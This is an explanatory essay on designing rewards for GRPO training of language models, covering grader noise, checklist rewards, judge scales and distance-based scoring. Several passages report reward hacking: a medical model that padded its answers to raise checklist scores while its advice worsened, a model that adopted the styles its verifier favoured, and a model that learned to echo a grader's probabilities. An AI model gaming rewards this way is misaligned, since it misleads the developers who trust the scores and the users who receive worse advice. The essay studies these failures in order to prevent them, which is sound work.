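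Noise can also make the worse answer look better. Suppose two answers deserve scores of 0.80 and 0.75, and the grader's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The grader will put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, so a wrong ordering affects training as strongly as a correct one. Averaging four independent gradings would cut the error rate to 24%, and averaging sixteen would cut it to 8%. A developer can also subtract a baseline without dividing, as related algorithms do according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

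Over thousands of groups, random errors push the model in no consistent direction, so they mainly slow its learning. Consistent bias is more dangerous. If a grader gives confident-sounding answers an extra 0.01, and the answers are otherwise equal, GRPO rewards the confident tone as strongly as it would a much larger difference in score. This could partly explain why the model in the Binary RAR study learned to write in styles that its verifier rated highly on a scale of 0 to 10, though nobody has tested that explanation.

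### When almost every answer fails

Pass/fail labels provide no training signal when every answer in a group fails, even if some answers were much better than others.

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, measured how often this might happen. They trained Qwen3-14B on questions about heart health, with six answers to each question. A judge model checked every answer against a list of things it should and shouldn't contain. Only 21 of 6,000 answers contained everything they should and nothing they shouldn't. A pass/fail reward would have given the rest zero, including answers with checklist scores of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.88. Those 21 came from at most 21 of the 1,000 groups of six, so at least 979 groups would have given the model nothing to learn from, because all six answers would have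 scored zero.

The researchers trained models with several graded rewards instead. The "hybrid" reward gives up to 15 points for the weighted share of positive criteria met, subtracts a penalty for violations, and adds 5 points for a perfect answer. The "complexity" reward raises a similar share to the power of 1.2 and adds a bonus for questions with long checklists. They tested the models on 500 heart questions from HealthBench.

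| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 36.2% |
| Weighted sum of criteria, with fixed weights | 39.6% |
| One overall rating of the answer | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 49.8% |
| Complexity | 50.2% |

The last two rewards clearly helped, but partial credit alone was not enough. The fixed-weight sum also gives partial credit, but its gain was not statistically significant. Another reward was above zero for all 6,000 answers and closely followed the checklist score, yet the model trained on it did not differ significantly from the original.

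Ahmadi and colleagues credit the complexity reward's success partly to its bonus for long checklists. But the bonus should have no effect under their formula for GRPO, because all six answers to a question share the same checklist. The bonus multiplies their rewards by the same number, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Answer length may explain more of the success, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The models trained with the two best rewards took almost 10 seconds to answer, compared with about 6 for the other trained models.

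The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. A clinician who reviewed 56 answers from the complexity model found 61% of them acceptable, but did not review the original model's answers for comparison. The study doesn't include a model trained on the pass/fail reward, so although it shows how rarely that reward would have given useful feedback, it doesn't show how badly such a model would have performed.

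A developer can also make a 0/1 reward less sparse by changing what counts as a pass. In the film study, an earlier method compared the model's recommendations with one person's suggestions at a time, and 55% of comparisons between lists gave no signal. Li, Jiang and colleagues gave full credit for any film that at least one person had suggested, which cut that share to 12%. Their models matched the score the earlier method reached after 2,000 steps in 25–53% as many steps.

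### Fact-checkers disagree about half-truths

Journalists have used graded verdicts for years. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact uses six levels: "true", "mostly true", "half true", "mostly false", "false" and "pants on fire". These levels measure more than closeness to the truth. A "half true" statement may be accurate but leave out key facts, and "pants on fire" means that a false statement is also ridiculous.

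*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact's ratings with those of the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which gives misleading claims one to four "Pinocchios". Both had checked only one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the range of "half true" and "mostly false". The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put overall agreement at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

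That draft also reported that 14 claims had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, found that none had. Lim had divided each scale into a true half and a false half, so neighboring ratings could count as opposites. In three cases, for example, PolitiFact rated a claim "half true" and the *Post* gave it three Pinocchios. Reducing a scale to pass/fail therefore doesn't always make it more reliable, because a dividing line through the middle can turn a small disagreement into a complete one.

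Later studies found a similar pattern. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two organizations' ratings of Donald Trump's statements during his first term as president. The ratings correlated at 0.45. The organizations agreed almost perfectly on "pants on fire" statements, but the number of Pinocchios given to "half true" statements looked almost random. Most disagreements were by one level. The *Post*'s data left out true statements and minor distortions, which probably lowered the correlation by removing the easiest distinctions. The fact-checkers almost always agreed on the simpler question of whether a statement was true or false.

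In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found 749 claims that PolitiFact and Snopes had both checked. The two gave the same rating to 69.6% of them. Merging "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false" raised agreement only to 74.2%. Most mismatches arose because the two used different rating systems, focused on different parts of a claim, or checked claims that were not identical. After allowing for these differences, the researchers found one real contradiction. A grader that applies one scale to one clearly stated claim could therefore be more consistent than these percentages suggest.

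### How many levels can a model judge use?

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared how language models and people graded research reports using checklists. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between them was 0.72–0.76 when the choices were pass and fail, and 0.53–0.57 when partial success was a third choice. The paper concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good answers from bad ones.

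The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Exact agreement is less likely with three choices than with two, even by chance, and it counts a small disagreement as a complete failure. In *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini judge matched the reference rating exactly only 44% of the time on criteria with ordered levels, but it was within one level 87% of the time. On a five-level scale from 0 to 1, a one-level mistake changes the reward by 0.25, while a wrong pass/fail verdict changes it by 1. However, the judge avoided the middle levels, so it didn't use all the detail the scale offered. *Autorubric* cautions against treating these results as proof that pass/fail criteria are always better.

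Several studies suggest that grading scales should be short. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numerical scales and found that people and models agreed most on the one from 0 to 5. *PersistBench* (2026) tested scales of five to ten points with three judge models on just 30 samples. Agreement was highest with five points, but even then all three models gave the same score only 40% of the time. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found five levels too fine for some criteria, even for human experts. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes converting three-level verdicts to two levels before using them as rewards, to remove noise from the middle category.

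Reliability also depends on what the judge is rating. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, a panel of models had a consistency of 0.82 on TruthfulQA, close to the 0.88 for people. On summary quality, consistency was 0.57 for models and 0.93 for people. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging for graded factual scores, though the judges did not rate how far a false answer was from the truth.

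Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language model judges tended to be wrong in the same places. On criteria with ordered levels, the judges' average error was in the same direction in 31 of 35 measurements. GRPO subtracts the average score of a group of answers to the same question, so it cancels this kind of error if the error is equally large for every answer. It doesn't cancel a preference for certain answers, such as long ones.

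A direct comparison of rewards favors splitting a rating into yes/no checks. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on reasoning problems with three different rewards: pass/fail for the final answer, a graded comparison with a reference answer, and the sum of yes/no verdicts on a checklist made for each question. The checklist reward gave the best average results. They had removed the division by the standard deviation, so its magnifying effect can't explain why the graded comparison did worse.

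*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) suggests that one reason checklists have an advantage is that a judge's random errors on different criteria partly cancel. If the errors are independent and there are twenty equally weighted criteria, the variance of the total score is a twentieth of what it would be with one criterion. Errors that the criteria share, such as a bias towards a certain style, don't cancel.

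### Good checks, bad total

The total score from a set of yes/no checks can be misleading even if every check is correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions using a weighted sum of criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the advice to seek care in a long text.

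The problem was visible before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point. The model could therefore make up for leaving out important advice by adding easy details.

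The model recovered a third of the loss when the same criteria were grouped and an answer got credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. The full method also rewrote each group and added a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 and the checklist score to 35.0. The method is a compromise between a sum and a single pass/fail label, and it still left the model well below its original score on the main decision.

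The heart study also used a sum-like reward and tested its models on checklists, so there could be a similar loss that its accuracy figures don't show. The clinician found five missed emergency referrals among the 56 answers, which may be a sign of such a loss, but without a review of the original model, we can't tell whether training caused them.

### Numbers and dates

Many of these difficulties disappear when the answer is a number, a date or a position on an agreed scale, such as the stage of a disease. A program can subtract the answer from the reference, and it always gives the same answer the same score. The answer's style doesn't affect the score. The program can also distinguish an error of 1 year from one of 99, while a model judge would need a very fine scale to do so.

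Grading by distance also tolerates small mistakes in the reference answer. If an encyclopedia gives a birth year that is one year too late, an exact-match grader fails every correct answer, while a distance grader marks them as off by one year. A pass/fail grader can get some of this benefit by allowing a margin. Li, Jiang and colleagues counted a recommended film as a match if its title was right and its release year was within two years of the recorded one.

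GRPO can still throw away the distances that the program has measured. In the table, the reward is minus the error in years.

| Errors of four answers, in years | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 100 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 1, 1, 99 | +0.59, +0.57, +0.57, −1.73 |
| 0, 1, 1, 99, with errors capped at 10 | +0.74, +0.49, +0.49, −1.72 |

An error of 2 years gets the same penalty as an error of 100 if the other three answers are each off by 1. Skipping the division would restore the difference, but then the few questions with enormous errors could dominate training. The third row shows that when one answer is wildly wrong, the exact answer gets hardly more credit than the near misses. Capping the error at 10 years widens that gap. A cap or a slowly rising penalty therefore works better with GRPO than the plain error, as long as the cap isn't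 so low that most wrong answers tie.

### When the grader is unsure too

Sometimes the grader can't determine the correct answer and can only assign probabilities to the possibilities. It can then calculate each answer's expected score, as in Niiniluoto's formula for expected truthlikeness. Suppose historians' evidence makes it 70% likely that an event happened in 1879 and 30% likely that it happened in 1880. The expected error is 0.3 years for "1879", 0.7 years for "1880" and 99.3 years for "1780". The grader's uncertainty affects how it ranks the first two answers, but the third is much worse whichever year is correct.

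The grader could instead pick one of the two years at random, in proportion to its probability, and treat it as the truth. This would give the same average score but add noise. Li, Jiang and colleagues proved a similar result for their recommendations. Averaging over everyone's suggestions, instead of drawing one person at random, leaves the expected update unchanged and never increases its variance, provided the trainer doesn't rescale the rewards within each group. In their film data, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Extending the result to uncertain facts is an inference, because people can like different films without any of them being wrong.

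An unsure grader is less suitable for teaching a model to state its confidence. Suppose the grader gives a claim a probability of 70% and the model, which knows more, has a credence of 95%. If the grader calculates the expected Brier penalty from its own probability, the model's penalty is 0.27 for saying "95%" and 0.21 for saying "70%". A model that can predict the grader's probabilities would therefore learn to repeat them, even when it has good reason to disagree. To reward a model for reporting its own credence, the developer needs questions whose answers are known by the time the grader scores the model.
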